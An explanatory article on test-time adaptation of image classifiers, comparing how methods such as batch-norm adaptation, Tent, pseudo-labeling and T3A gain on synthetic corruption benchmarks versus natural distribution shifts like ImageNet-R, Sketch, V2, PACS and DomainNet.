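# Why test-time adaptation gains more on synthetic image corruptions than on natural distribution shifts

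## Test-time adaptation and the datasets used to test it

Test-time adaptation changes a trained machine-learning model while it is in use, based on the inputs it receives and without the correct answers. Researchers have studied it mostly on image classifiers. An image classifier takes an image and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list, perhaps 0.90 for "tortoise" and 0.06 for "sea turtle", and its prediction is the class with the highest probability. Training runs labeled images through a network and adjusts the network's parameters (its millions of internal numbers) until the probabilities agree with the labels. In most of this research the labeled images come from ImageNet, which has 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes and another 50,000 photographs (the validation set) for measuring how well the trained network does.

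That measurement is a good forecast only if later images resemble the training photographs, and often they do not. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, give the examples of X-ray images from a different machine, dirt that builds up on a factory camera, and a car that drives into a sandstorm. Any difference like these between training data and test data is called a distribution shift. The term comes from treating each dataset as a sample from a probability distribution over pairs of an image *x* and its label *y*. Under covariate shift, the distribution of images changes but the right label for any given image does not. For example, fog changes how a dog looks in a photograph, but the right label is still "dog". Under label shift, the frequency of the classes changes, as when a wildlife camera moves to a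 forest where almost all the animals are deer.

A model in use receives a stream of unlabeled images, usually in batches of some dozens. One foggy image may be an oddity, but the average contrast of a hundred foggy images differs measurably from that of a hundred clear ones, and a computer can calculate the difference without knowing what any image shows. Schneider and colleagues use this to argue that testing a model on each image separately underestimates how well it could do when the same disturbance persists over many images, as in a hospital or a sandstorm.

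### What the method may use, and when

If labels were available, the routine repair would be fine-tuning, which means collecting sandstorm pictures, paying people to label them, and continuing to train the model on them. Domain adaptation, an older field, needs no new labels. It trains on labeled images from the original setting (the source) together with unlabeled images from the new one (the target). Test-time adaptation uses neither new labels nor the original training data. *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) sets out the strict form, in which the method has only the trained model and the unlabeled test images. A company may distribute a model but withhold its training data for reasons of privacy or profit, and reprocessing a million images on a device in the field may take too much computation. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (Rusak, Schneider and colleagues,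 2021) adds that a hospital model's developers may not know which scanner it will be used with, and that the law or the hospital may forbid sharing the images that would show this.

Fully test-time adaptation also differs from test-time training, which changes the original training so that the network learns a side task, such as predicting how an image has been rotated, and continues training on that task during use. Test-time training therefore requires control over the original training, whereas fully test-time adaptation can start from any suitable model that someone else has trained. The model before adaptation is called the source model, and it is the baseline for every comparison.

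Methods also differ in how long they keep their changes to the model. Episodic adaptation adjusts the source model to one batch, predicts that batch, and then discards the adjustment. Online adaptation carries the changes forward from batch to batch. In Wang and colleagues' default version, the update comes after the prediction, so the learned changes from one batch affect predictions only from the next batch on. Offline adaptation processes the whole unlabeled test set, often several times, before predicting. *Benchmarking Test-Time Adaptation against Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Yu, Sheng and colleagues, 2023) compares all three settings, calling them test-time batch, online and domain adaptation. The setting matters when comparing results because an offline method adapts to every test image before predicting any, while an online method makes most of its predictions using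 only part of the test set. Errors can also build up across batches in online adaptation, but not in episodic adaptation.

### Batch normalization

The cheapest form of test-time adaptation exploits a component that many image networks contain anyway. A network works in layers, and each layer passes numbers, called activations, to the next. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, proposed rescaling these activations so that their mean and variance stay steady during training. For an activation *x* the layer computes

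$$y = \gamma \, \frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2 + \epsilon}} + \beta$$

where μ is the mean, σ² the variance, and ε a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In an image network each channel (one filter's responses across the whole image) has its own set of these numbers.

Training adjusts γ (the scale) and β (the shift) to reduce error, as it does every other parameter. The mean and variance are instead statistics that the layer computes from the current batch during training. Once training ends, the layer stores fixed values for them, estimated over the training set. Ioffe and Szegedy fixed the mean and variance so that the output for an image would depend on that image alone, not on the others in its batch.

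The stored values describe training photographs and may be wrong under a shift. Suppose a channel had a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 2 in training, so an activation of 6 normalizes to (6 − 4)/2 = 1. If fog adds 3 to every activation in the channel, the same feature of the same object gives 9, which the stored statistics normalize to 2.5. The next layer then receives a value that its training did not prepare it for. Normalizing with the mean of the foggy images, 7, gives 1 again.

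BN adaptation replaces the stored means and variances with those of the test images and leaves γ, β and every other parameter unchanged. The method is called AdaBN in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020), prediction-time batch normalization in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift* (2020), and PredBN in Yu and colleagues' benchmark.

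### Entropy

The other simple form does change parameters, and for that it needs something to improve. Without labels it cannot measure error, so it measures how spread out the predicted probabilities are. Entropy does this:

$$H = -\sum_c p_c \log p_c$$

where *p*<sub>c</sub> is the probability that the model assigns to class *c*. Take three classes and the natural logarithm. A confident prediction of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 has an entropy of about 0.11. An unsure prediction of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 has an entropy of about 1.09, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three equal probabilities. The formula contains no label, so a confident wrong answer has the same low entropy as a confident right one.

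Entropy minimization adjusts parameters so that predictions on test images become more confident. Tent, from Wang and colleagues, does this on top of BN adaptation, changing only γ and β. Pseudo-labeling trains the model on its own most probable class as if that were the correct label. The model that produces the labels (the teacher) may lag behind the one trained on them (the student), and some versions discard images whose top probability falls below a threshold. Rusak and colleagues point out that pseudo-labeling becomes entropy minimization if the teacher produces its full set of probabilities instead of one class and is updated at every step so that it always matches the student.

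### Corruption benchmarks

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which was built by applying programmed filters to ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. It has 15 corruptions in four groups: noise (Gaussian, shot and impulse), blur (defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), weather (snow, frost, fog and brightness) and digital (contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression). Each corruption comes at five severities, which gives 75 corrupted copies of the validation set. The paper also provides four extra corruptions, so some later papers count 19. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C were made the same way from the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10 and of CIFAR-100, which are older datasets of 32-by-32-pixel images with 10 and 100 classes.

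Each corrupted image is a filtered copy of a clean one, so any rise in error comes from the filter. The object, its pose, its background and the frequency of its class stay the same, although at high severity the filter can hide much of the object. Researchers disagree about how much it hides. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark on steering image representations, leaves out severity 5 because it alters the pictures too drastically, whereas Yu and colleagues test adaptation only at severity 5, as does another benchmark study, *On Pitfalls of Test-Time Adaptation* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2023).

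### Test sets with natural shifts

A natural shift comes from how people made or collected the images, not from a programmed filter. The images can be pencil drawings as well as photographs. Five datasets with natural shifts are used to test models trained on ImageNet.

ImageNet-R, introduced by Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues in *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), has 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, including paintings, cartoons, embroidery, origami, tattoos and toys. The researchers gathered the images mostly from Flickr. Paid workers checked them first, followed by graduate students. ImageNet's annotators, by contrast, were instructed to collect only photographs. Because ImageNet-R covers only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, experimenters commonly restrict a model's predictions to those 200, as *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) does.

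ImageNet-Sketch has 50 black-and-white sketches for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Wang, Ge and colleagues (*Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, 2019) collected them by searching Google Images for "sketch of" followed by each class name. They removed irrelevant images by hand and added flipped and rotated copies to classes with fewer than 50.

ImageNet-A contains 7,500 unmodified photographs in 200 classes. To build it, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues kept only pictures that ResNet-50 models (a standard 50-layer design) misclassified (*Natural Adversarial Examples*, 2019).

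ImageNet-V2 was meant to have no distribution shift from ImageNet. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the original collection process, using the same website, a similar upload period and similar instructions to annotators, to gather 10,000 new photographs. Models trained on ImageNet still lost 11 to 14 points of accuracy, which the researchers attributed to slightly harder images. They had already done the same for CIFAR-10 in *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), which produced CIFAR-10.1, a set of about 2,000 images from Tiny Images, the larger collection that CIFAR-10 came from.

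ImageNet-D is both an ImageNet test set and a domain dataset. Rusak and colleagues made it from DomainNet, which has 345 classes in six styles (clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings, real photographs and sketches). They kept the 164 classes that they could match to ImageNet's, so that ImageNet models can be tested on it without retraining. These correspond to 463 ImageNet classes because ImageNet's classes are finer.

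Domain datasets hold the same classes in several styles, or domains, and experimenters usually train a source model on one domain and test it on another. Office-Home has 15,588 images in 65 classes of everyday objects, divided into art, clip art, product pictures and real-world photographs. PACS has 9,991 images in seven classes, divided into photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. For DomainNet, Yu and colleagues use a subset with 126 classes and four domains, which range from 18,703 clip-art images to 70,358 real images. Four domains give twelve ordered pairs of training and test domains, because adapting from photographs to sketches is a different task from adapting from sketches to photographs.

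WILDS (Koh, Sagawa et al., 2021) gathers datasets from practical uses, including tissue slides from hospitals not in the training data, wildlife camera photographs from new sites, and satellite images from later years.

None of these datasets pairs its images with clean versions, as ImageNet-C does, and in most of them several things change at once. A sketch of a tortoise differs from a photograph of one in color, texture, outline, background and which features the artist chose to draw. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues complained in 2020 that when a dataset varies time, camera and location together, nobody can tell which of them caused the drop in accuracy. ImageNet-C, V2, R and Sketch still remain standard, and *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?* (2025) uses all four.

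### Counting errors

Top-1 error is the percentage of images for which the model's most probable class is wrong. The gain from adaptation is the source model's error minus the adapted model's error on the same test data, in percentage points. A drop from 60% to 50% is a gain of 10 points, and the gain is negative if adaptation raises the error.

Papers on ImageNet-C often report mean corruption error (mCE) instead. Hendrycks and Dietterich reasoned that some corruptions are harder than others, and so they divided a model's error by that of AlexNet, a network from 2012, before averaging:

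$$\text{mCE} = \frac{100}{15} \sum_{c=1}^{15} \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}(\text{model})}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}(\text{AlexNet})}$$

Here *E*<sub>s,c</sub> is the top-1 error on corruption *c* at severity *s*. AlexNet scores 100 by definition. An unadapted ResNet-50 scores 57 on brightness, which means it makes 57% as many errors as AlexNet on that corruption. It scores 89 on glass blur and averages 76.7 over the 15 corruptions.

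The unadapted network with an mCE of 76.7 has a top-1 error of 60.8% over all severities (39.2% accuracy), according to Schneider and colleagues. At severity 5 alone, Yu and colleagues measure an error of about 82% (18% accuracy). mCE is scaled by AlexNet's error, which is roughly 80% on the corrupted images, so a gain of ten points in mCE corresponds to about eight points of top-1 error.

A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet photographs makes far more errors on noisy photographs than on clean ones, and far more on drawings than on photographs. BN adaptation and entropy minimization can be applied in both cases with the same network and code, and without labels. Why do they recover more of the lost accuracy when a programmed filter has altered the images than when the images were made or collected in a different way?

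## Gains on ImageNet-C compared with ImageNet-R, Sketch, A and V2

Almost every method tried on ImageNet-V2 gains nothing or loses a little. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, results range from a large loss to a gain of fifteen points, depending on the method and the model. Gains on these two datasets are usually smaller than on ImageNet-C, but for some models the difference is slight. ImageNet-A needs separate treatment because of how its creators chose the images.

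### Replacing the statistics only

Two groups measured BN adaptation on these test sets in 2020. Schneider and colleagues re-estimated a ResNet-50's means and variances on each corrupted copy of the validation set. Its mCE on ImageNet-C fell from 76.7 to 62.2 and its top-1 error from 60.8% to 49.3%, a gain of 11.5 points. Batches of just 8 images, with the training statistics mixed in to steady the estimate, lowered mCE to 65.0. All 25 pretrained networks they tried improved, typically by about ten points of mCE.

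The same ResNet-50 gained 3.9 points on ImageNet-R (from 63.8% error to 59.9%) and 2.2 points on ObjectNet (from 78.2% to 76.0%). ObjectNet contains 50,000 photographs in 313 classes, 109 of which match ImageNet's. The network gained nothing on ImageNet-V2, and its error on ImageNet-A stayed above 99%. Adaptation also needed more data where the gains were smaller. Without the training statistics, it matched the unadapted network with batches of about 8 images on ImageNet-C, but needed more than 32 on ImageNet-R and more than 64 on ObjectNet.

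Schneider and colleagues also trained a ResNet-50 with group normalization, which computes its means and variances within each image and so has no stored values to replace. Without adaptation, its error rate on ObjectNet was 70.8%, 5.2 points lower than that of the adapted network with batch normalization. On ImageNet-C, however, the adapted network did much better, with an mCE of 62.2 against 72.4.

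In the second study, *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, Nado, Padhy and colleagues at Google found that a ResNet-50 with BN adaptation reached an mCE of 60.28 on ImageNet-C. On ImageNet-V2, adaptation raised its error by 3.7 points, from 37.98% to 41.68%, and raised the error of an ensemble of ten networks by 3.4 points. On ImageNet-A they used a DenseNet-121, another convolutional network, and its error hardly changed (98.20% before, 98.13% after). Calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, fell from 0.085 to 0.065 on ImageNet-V2 and from 0.41 to 0.29 on ImageNet-A. BN adaptation therefore made the models less overconfident on natural shifts but not more accurate.

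For an ordinary ResNet-50, the gain on ImageNet-C was about three times the gain on ImageNet-R, but that ratio depends on the model. Schneider and colleagues repeated both measurements on networks trained on heavily distorted images to make them robust. For the most robust of these, a ResNeXt-101, BN adaptation cut top-1 error by 5.1 points on ImageNet-C and 3.9 on ImageNet-R. The gain on ImageNet-R was the same as for the ordinary ResNet-50, but the gain on ImageNet-C was smaller because training on distorted images had already removed much of the error that BN adaptation removes there.

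BN adaptation can also fail on ImageNet-C. It barely improved a ResNeXt-101 pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images (51.7 to 51.6 mCE) and made a larger version worse (45.7 to 47.3). Nado and colleagues found that it also worsened performance on ImageNet-C for an EfficientNet pretrained on 300 million extra images. They suspect that the extra images already included many resembling the corrupted ones, so the stored statistics suited the corrupted images better than estimates from a small batch.

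### Adding pseudo-labels and entropy

Rusak and colleagues (2021) went further and trained γ and β on the test images. Their main method, robust pseudo-labeling, replaces the usual loss, −log *p*, with

$$\ell = \frac{1 - p^{\,q}}{q}$$

where *p* is the probability that the model being trained gives to the pseudo-label, and *q* lies between 0 and 1. As *q* approaches 0 this becomes the usual loss. The difference matters for doubtful labels. At *p* = 0.1 the usual loss has a slope of 10, but with *q* = 0.5 the slope is about 3, so an image whose label is probably wrong pulls less on the parameters.

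The most important settings were the learning rate and the number of passes over the data, because both pseudo-labeling and entropy minimization collapsed (the model's predictions degenerated) if they ran for too long. Rusak and colleagues chose these settings on ImageNet-C's four extra corruptions and kept them for ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A, so no labels from the natural test sets influenced the choice.

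The experiments used a ResNet-50, with 26 million parameters, and an EfficientNet-L2, with 480 million. The EfficientNet-L2 was trained with Noisy Student, a form of self-training in which a model learns from another model's labels on 300 million images. The table gives mean corruption error (mCE) for ImageNet-C and top-1 error for the other sets. The percentages in brackets are the share of the starting error that adaptation removed.

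| Model | Test set | Unadapted | Robust pseudo-labeling | Entropy minimization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-C | 76.7 | 50.5 (34%) | 51.6 (33%) |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet-R | 63.8 | 54.1 (15%) | 56.1 (12%) |
| EfficientNet-L2 | ImageNet-C | 28.3 | 22.0 (22%) | 23.0 (19%) |
| EfficientNet-L2 | ImageNet-R | 23.5 | 17.4 (26%) | 19.7 (16%) |
| EfficientNet-L2 | ImageNet-A | 16.5 | 14.8 (10%) | 15.5 (6%) |

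The ResNet-50 still gained more on ImageNet-C than on ImageNet-R, although its 9.7-point gain on ImageNet-R was two and a half times what BN adaptation achieved on the same network. For EfficientNet-L2, the gains from pseudo-labeling were nearly equal, at 6.1 points on ImageNet-R and 6.3 on ImageNet-C. These gains removed 26% of its errors on ImageNet-R and 22% on ImageNet-C.

This reversal comes from one model and one method. With entropy minimization, the same model reduced error by 19% on ImageNet-C and 16% on ImageNet-R, the usual order. Still, the reversal shows that adapting only γ and β can help on renditions. The method also worked where BN adaptation had failed, lowering the mCE of the ResNeXt-101 pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images from 51.7 to 40.9.

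### Why a ResNet-50 stays at chance on ImageNet-A

Pseudo-labeling took the ResNet-50 from 0% to 0.13% accuracy on ImageNet-A. Guessing among 1,000 classes gives 0.1%.

Test-time adaptation gains less on ImageNet-A than on ImageNet-C because ImageNet-A contains only photographs that ResNet-50 models misclassified. The network therefore starts by training on 7,500 wrong pseudo-labels. Entropy minimization also reinforces these errors, since raising confidence strengthens whichever class already scores highest.

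Test-time adaptation can help even when starting accuracy is very low. *Entropy Is Not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2024) reports that an unadapted ResNet-50 correctly classifies 2.2% of images with Gaussian noise at severity 5, and that Tent raises this to 29.2%. Tent replaces the batch-normalization statistics as well as minimizing entropy. On noisy images, the new statistics alone correct many predictions, which entropy minimization can then reinforce. On ImageNet-A, error stays above 99% with the new statistics, so there are almost no correct predictions to reinforce.

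Adaptation can help more on ImageNet-A when the model was not used to select the images. EfficientNet-L2 classifies about five in six of them correctly before adaptation, so most of its pseudo-labels are correct, and it gains 1.7 points. *ZOTTA* (2026), a paper on adaptation without gradients, reports that a ResNet-50 with group normalization reaches 13.9% accuracy on ImageNet-A after Tent and 20.2% after SAR, a 2023 variant of entropy minimization that skips uncertain images and guards against large, noisy updates. Because these results differ by 6.3 points, at least one of the methods must have changed the model's accuracy. The flat result for the standard ResNet-50 is therefore due more to how the dataset was selected than to the general difficulty of the photographs.

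### Sketches and renditions with later methods

The widest comparison of methods on the same networks comes from Marsden, Döbler and Yang (2023), in *Universal Test-time Adaptation through Weight Ensembling, Diversity Weighting, and Prior Correction*. They adapted a ResNet-50 and two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-B, which process an image as a set of patches and have no batch normalization. All methods ran online. Their own method, ROID, gives more weight to images with confident predictions and to images whose predictions differ from the recent average, which keeps the model from drifting toward a few classes. After every update it also moves the parameters slightly back toward the source model:

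$$\theta_{t+1} = 0.99\,\theta_t + 0.01\,\theta_0$$

where θ<sub>0</sub> are the source model's parameters and θ<sub>t</sub> the current ones. EATA, a method from 2022, also skips uncertain images and images that resemble earlier ones, but it needs some data from the original training domain. The table shows gains in points of top-1 error, with ImageNet-C at severity 5.

| Backbone | Method | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-Sketch |
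|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | BN adaptation | 13.4 | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| ResNet-50 | Tent | 19.4 | 6.2 | 6.4 |
| ResNet-50 | EATA | 24.0 | 9.6 | 11.4 |
| ResNet-50 | ROID | 27.5 | 12.6 | 11.6 |
| ViT-B/16 | Tent | 5.7 | 2.7 | 0.1 |
| ViT-B/16 | SAR | 8.5 | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| ViT-B/16 | EATA | 10.4 | 7.0 | 10.9 |
| ViT-B/16 | ROID | 15.2 | 11.8 | 12.0 |
| Swin-B | Tent | 0.0 | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| Swin-B | SAR | 0.3 | 1.2 | −4.2 |
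| Swin-B | EATA | 11.2 | 4.3 | 7.9 |
| Swin-B | ROID | 17.0 | 8.4 | 9.6 |

With the ResNet-50, every method gains at least twice as much on ImageNet-C as on ImageNet-R or ImageNet-Sketch. Part of the difference is that the unadapted network has more room to improve on ImageNet-C, where its error rate is 82.0% at severity 5, compared with 75.9% on ImageNet-Sketch and 63.8% on ImageNet-R. But ImageNet-C also shows larger gains as a share of the error that the shift adds. Rusak and colleagues measured a ResNet-50's error on clean ImageNet at 23.9%, so the shift adds 58.1 points on ImageNet-C and 52.0 on ImageNet-Sketch. (The same calculation doesn't work for ImageNet-R, which covers only 200 classes.) BN adaptation removes 23% of the added error on ImageNet-C and 4% on ImageNet-Sketch, a ratio of about five. ROID, a better method, removes 47% and 22%, a ratio of about two.

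The pattern is different for the transformers. ViT-B/16 gains slightly more from EATA on sketches than on corruptions, and ROID improves it by 15.2 points on ImageNet-C, 11.8 on ImageNet-R and 12.0 on ImageNet-Sketch. But Tent barely changes its error on sketches, and SAR raises Swin-B's error there by 4.2 points. CoTTA, a 2022 method that averages predictions over several altered versions of each image, raised ViT-B/16's error on both ImageNet-C, from 60.2% to 77.0%, and ImageNet-Sketch, from 70.6% to 95.5%.

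This experiment understates some gains on ImageNet-C because the model passed through all 15 corruptions in a row without a reset, whereas ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch each came as a single test set. Lee and colleagues reset the model between datasets, and with their procedure Tent gained 25.1 points with a ResNet-50 instead of 19.4. Their own method, DeYO, gained 30.6 points. It shuffles patches of each image and adapts only to images whose predicted class loses much of its probability as a result, on the reasoning that such predictions depend on the object's shape.

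Gains on natural shifts still vary widely in results from 2025 and 2026. *When Test-Time Adaptation Meets Self-Supervised Models* (2025) compares a supervised model with three models pretrained without labels, using DINO, MoCo and iBOT. With the supervised model, Tent gained 4.4 points on ImageNet-R and 4.2 on ImageNet-Sketch, while the paper's own method, AWS, gained 9.8 and 9.5. With the iBOT model, Tent gained 0.7 and 0.1, while AWS gained 8.2 and 15.0. A third method, FOA, raised the MoCo model's error by 6.0 points on ImageNet-R and 10.2 on ImageNet-Sketch, although it helped the other three models on both.

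*DOME* (2026) reports an error of 33.3% on ImageNet-C, 31.3% on ImageNet-R and 46.1% on ImageNet-Sketch. In the same comparison, DeYO, an older method, has errors of 33.6%, 31.3% and 49.7%, so DOME leads by 0.3 points on corruptions and 3.6 on sketches. This lead comes partly from pre-training on synthetic domains before any test images are used, so the sketch result is not a gain from test-time adaptation alone.

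### ImageNet-V2

Better methods have not produced a comparable improvement on ImageNet-V2, where an unadapted ResNet-50 has a 36.8% error rate. *Tempora* (2026), which evaluates adaptation under time constraints, also reports results for nine methods on this network without those constraints. Their error rates range from 36.8% to 37.4%. DeYO only matches the unadapted network, and BN adaptation does worst.

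Schirmer, Zhang and Nalisnick (2024), in *Temporal Test-Time Adaptation with State-Space Models*, found the same with eight methods, after searching over settings for each existing method. All eight raised the error on shuffled images, by 0.03 to 1.5 points. The eight included their own method, STAD, which adjusts only the last layer and raised it by 0.8 points. In the same study, BN adaptation gained 12 points on CIFAR-10-C, averaged over the five severities, and CoTTA gained nearly 15.

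On ImageNet-V2, BN adaptation with batches of 64 lowered the accuracy of Schirmer and colleagues' ResNet-50 by half a point, while Nado and colleagues' ResNet-50 lost 3.7 points with BN adaptation. The size of the loss evidently depends on details of the network and the procedure.

Adaptation also causes a small loss of accuracy when there is no shift at all. In *Test-Time Adaptation to Distribution Shift by Confidence Maximization and Input Transformation*, Mummadi, Rambach and colleagues (2021) adapted several networks to clean ImageNet validation images as a check. Their two methods, which keep learning from images that the model already classifies with high confidence, raised error by 1.5 to 2.5 percentage points, and Tent raised it by less. Mummadi and colleagues attribute the increase to the model's own predictions being less reliable than the true labels it was trained on. ImageNet-V2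 was built by repeating ImageNet's collection process, so its images are close to the clean case, and adaptation has little to correct but still adds some error.

Models that start with higher error are the exceptions. In the 2025 comparison of self-supervised models, none of the five methods lowered the supervised model's error on ImageNet-V2. With the other three models, AWS gained between 0.5 and 0.7 points. The largest gain was 1.4 points, from SAR with the MoCo model, which started at 47.2% error. The same combination gained 11.4 points on ImageNet-R.

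## Gains on Office-Home, PACS, DomainNet, CIFAR-10.1 and WILDS

On the ImageNet test sets, test-time adaptation gains a lot on corruptions, less on drawings and renditions, and nothing on re-collected photographs. Results on other datasets only partly match this pattern. BN adaptation and Tent fail to reduce errors on CIFAR-10.1, as on ImageNet-V2. But on PACS, which contains paintings, cartoons and sketches as well as photographs, they remove about as large a share of the errors as on corrupted images.

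### Ten methods on six test sets

Zhao and colleagues (2023) ran ten methods on three corruption benchmarks and three natural shifts, using a 26-layer ResNet for the CIFAR images and a ResNet-50 for larger ones. They chose each method's learning rate and number of steps with the test labels (oracle selection), so the results are upper estimates of what the methods can achieve.

The table shows top-1 error in percent, with corruptions at severity 5 and Tent and SHOT running online. SHOT (2020) keeps the last layer fixed and trains the rest of the network on pseudo-labels. Its loss also rewards confident predictions on each image and an even spread of predictions over the classes. T3A changes only the last layer.

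| Test set | Source model | BN adaptation | Tent | SHOT | T3A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 44.3 | 27.5 | 21.7 | 21.0 | 40.3 |
| CIFAR-100-C | 68.7 | 56.5 | 49.9 | 46.8 | 67.6 |
| ImageNet-C | 82.4 | 72.3 | 61.9 | 62.4 | 83.1 |
| PACS | 39.5 | 27.6 | 22.7 | 17.8 | 31.0 |
| Office-Home | 39.2 | 39.6 | 37.6 | 35.5 | 35.7 |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 12.8 | 19.0 | 17.9 | 14.8 | 12.5 |

The source models make errors at almost the same rate on PACS and Office-Home, and both datasets mix photographs with art, yet Tent gained 16.8 points on PACS and 1.6 on Office-Home. Tent removed 43% of the errors on PACS, compared with 51% on CIFAR-10-C and 25% on ImageNet-C. SHOT removed 55% on PACS and 53% on CIFAR-10-C. A natural shift can therefore produce a gain as large as those usually seen on corruptions, but the source model's error rate does not predict which natural shifts will.

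PACS has 7 classes and Office-Home has 65. A batch of 64 PACS images contains about nine of each class, so its means and variances depend less on which classes are sampled. That cannot be the whole explanation, because BN adaptation gains 10.1 points on ImageNet-C, which has 1,000 classes.

The table reports the effects of Tent's two steps, BN adaptation and entropy minimization, separately. Entropy minimization lowered error on all four test sets, by 5.8 points on CIFAR-10-C, 4.9 on PACS, 2.0 on Office-Home and 1.1 on CIFAR-10.1. The effect of BN adaptation varied far more. It lowered error by 16.8 points on CIFAR-10-C and 11.9 on PACS, but raised it by 0.4 on Office-Home and 6.2 on CIFAR-10.1. BN adaptation therefore accounts for most of the difference in gains between corruptions and natural shifts on these test sets.

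The CIFAR-10.1 results fit the same pattern. Five methods lowered the error in at least one version, and Zhao and colleagues classify four of them (SHOT, T3A, MEMO and test-time training) as leaving batch normalization alone. The fifth, NOTE, mixes the stored normalization statistics with those of each image. The best was MEMO, which adapts to one image at a time by making altered copies of it and minimizing the entropy of their averaged prediction. Its episodic version reduced the error from 12.8% to 10.8%. BN adaptation, Tent, SAR, CoTTA and conjugate pseudo-labeling (a relative of Tent) all ended at least 4.3 points worse than the source model, even with settings chosen using the test labels.

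The size of the loss in accuracy depends on the network, however. Schirmer and colleagues started from a model with 88.25% accuracy on CIFAR-10.1, and BN adaptation lowered it by only 1.8 points. Their method, STAD, raised accuracy by 0.17 points, which is three or four images out of 2,000.

Averages over datasets can obscure these differences. Tent's mean error over CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-10.1, Office-Home and PACS fell from 34.0% to 25.0%, but all of that improvement came from CIFAR-10-C and PACS.

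### Adjusting only the last layer

Iwasawa and Matsuo, in *Test-Time Classifier Adjustment Module for Model-Agnostic Domain Generalization* (2021), proposed T3A, which leaves almost the entire network as it was. The layers before the last one turn an image into a list of numbers, the feature vector *z*. The last layer holds one weight vector for each class and scores the class by how well that vector lines up with *z*. T3A uses each weight vector as a first estimate of what the class typically looks like, called a prototype. When the model classifies a test image confidently, T3A adds that image's features to the prototype of the predicted class. It then assigns each image to the class with the best-matching prototype:

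$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_c \; z \cdot p_c$$

where *p*<sub>c</sub> is the current prototype of class *c*. If the features of clip-art dogs all lie a little to one side of those of photographed dogs, the dog prototype moves toward them. The method needs no gradients and changes no earlier layer.

Yu and colleagues compared T3A with a dozen other methods in 2023. They used a different network for each corruption benchmark and trained separate source models for Office-Home and DomainNet. They chose settings on the first task of each dataset (Gaussian noise for corruptions, art to clip art for Office-Home) and kept them for the remaining tasks, so settings tuned on corruptions did not put the natural shifts at a disadvantage.

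The table gives the source model's accuracy, then each method's gain in percentage points. The last four rows are offline methods. "Ten passes" means an online method went through the test set ten times.

| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source accuracy | 56.5 | 53.6 | 18.2 | 59.8 | 56.7 |
| BN adaptation | 22.6 | 10.3 | 13.5 | −0.5 | 2.3 |
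| EATA | 25.0 | 15.2 | 30.2 | 0.9 | 4.2 |
| CoTTA | 24.2 | 10.8 | 20.8 | 0.7 | 4.3 |
| T3A | 4.7 | −15.8 | −0.1 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Tent, ten passes | 25.2 | 15.6 | 26.7 | 3.0 | 1.7 |
| CoTTA, ten passes | 27.6 | 14.7 | 28.5 | 1.5 | 9.6 |
| NRC | 25.6 | 13.3 | 14.0 | 9.8 | 9.1 |
| AdaContrast | 27.7 | 14.0 | 9.3 | 7.8 | 12.5 |

BN adaptation works well on all three corruption benchmarks but barely helps on the two natural shifts. Its Office-Home average combines gains and losses. It raised accuracy on five of the twelve domain pairs, including a gain of 2.3 points from clip art to art, but lost 5.2 points from art to product pictures. On DomainNet, the results ranged from a loss of 2.5 points to a gain of 8.7. Yu and colleagues suspect that natural shifts change the batch-normalization means and variances too little for replacing them to help.

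T3A was the worst of the online methods on every corruption benchmark but the best of them on both natural shifts. Yu and colleagues point out that the other online methods rely on BN adaptation and so perform worse wherever it does badly. They also credit an extra layer they added to the networks for the natural shifts, which may give the last layer more informative features.

The poor result on corruptions fits the method's design. Noise distorts what the early layers compute, and moving the prototypes cannot restore information that those layers have lost. Schirmer and colleagues found that methods adapting the body of the network do better on CIFAR-10-C than those adapting the last layer, and they give the same explanation.

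T3A's loss of 15.8 points on CIFAR-100-C is probably specific to one network or setting, since Zhao and colleagues measured a gain of 1.1 points on the same benchmark. In their tests, T3A's advantage on natural shifts also varied by dataset. It gained 3.5 points on Office-Home, where only SHOT did better, but on PACS it gained half as much as Tent.

### What offline methods recover

NRC and AdaContrast did much better on natural shifts than any online method. NRC trains the network to give the same class to images with similar features. AdaContrast uses pseudo-labels that it corrects by a vote among similar images. It also uses contrastive learning, which trains the network to produce similar features for two altered copies of one image and different features for different images. On DomainNet, AdaContrast gained 12.5 points, over five times as much as BN adaptation. Unlabeled drawings and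 paintings therefore contain information that could correct many of the source model's errors, but the simple methods use little of it.

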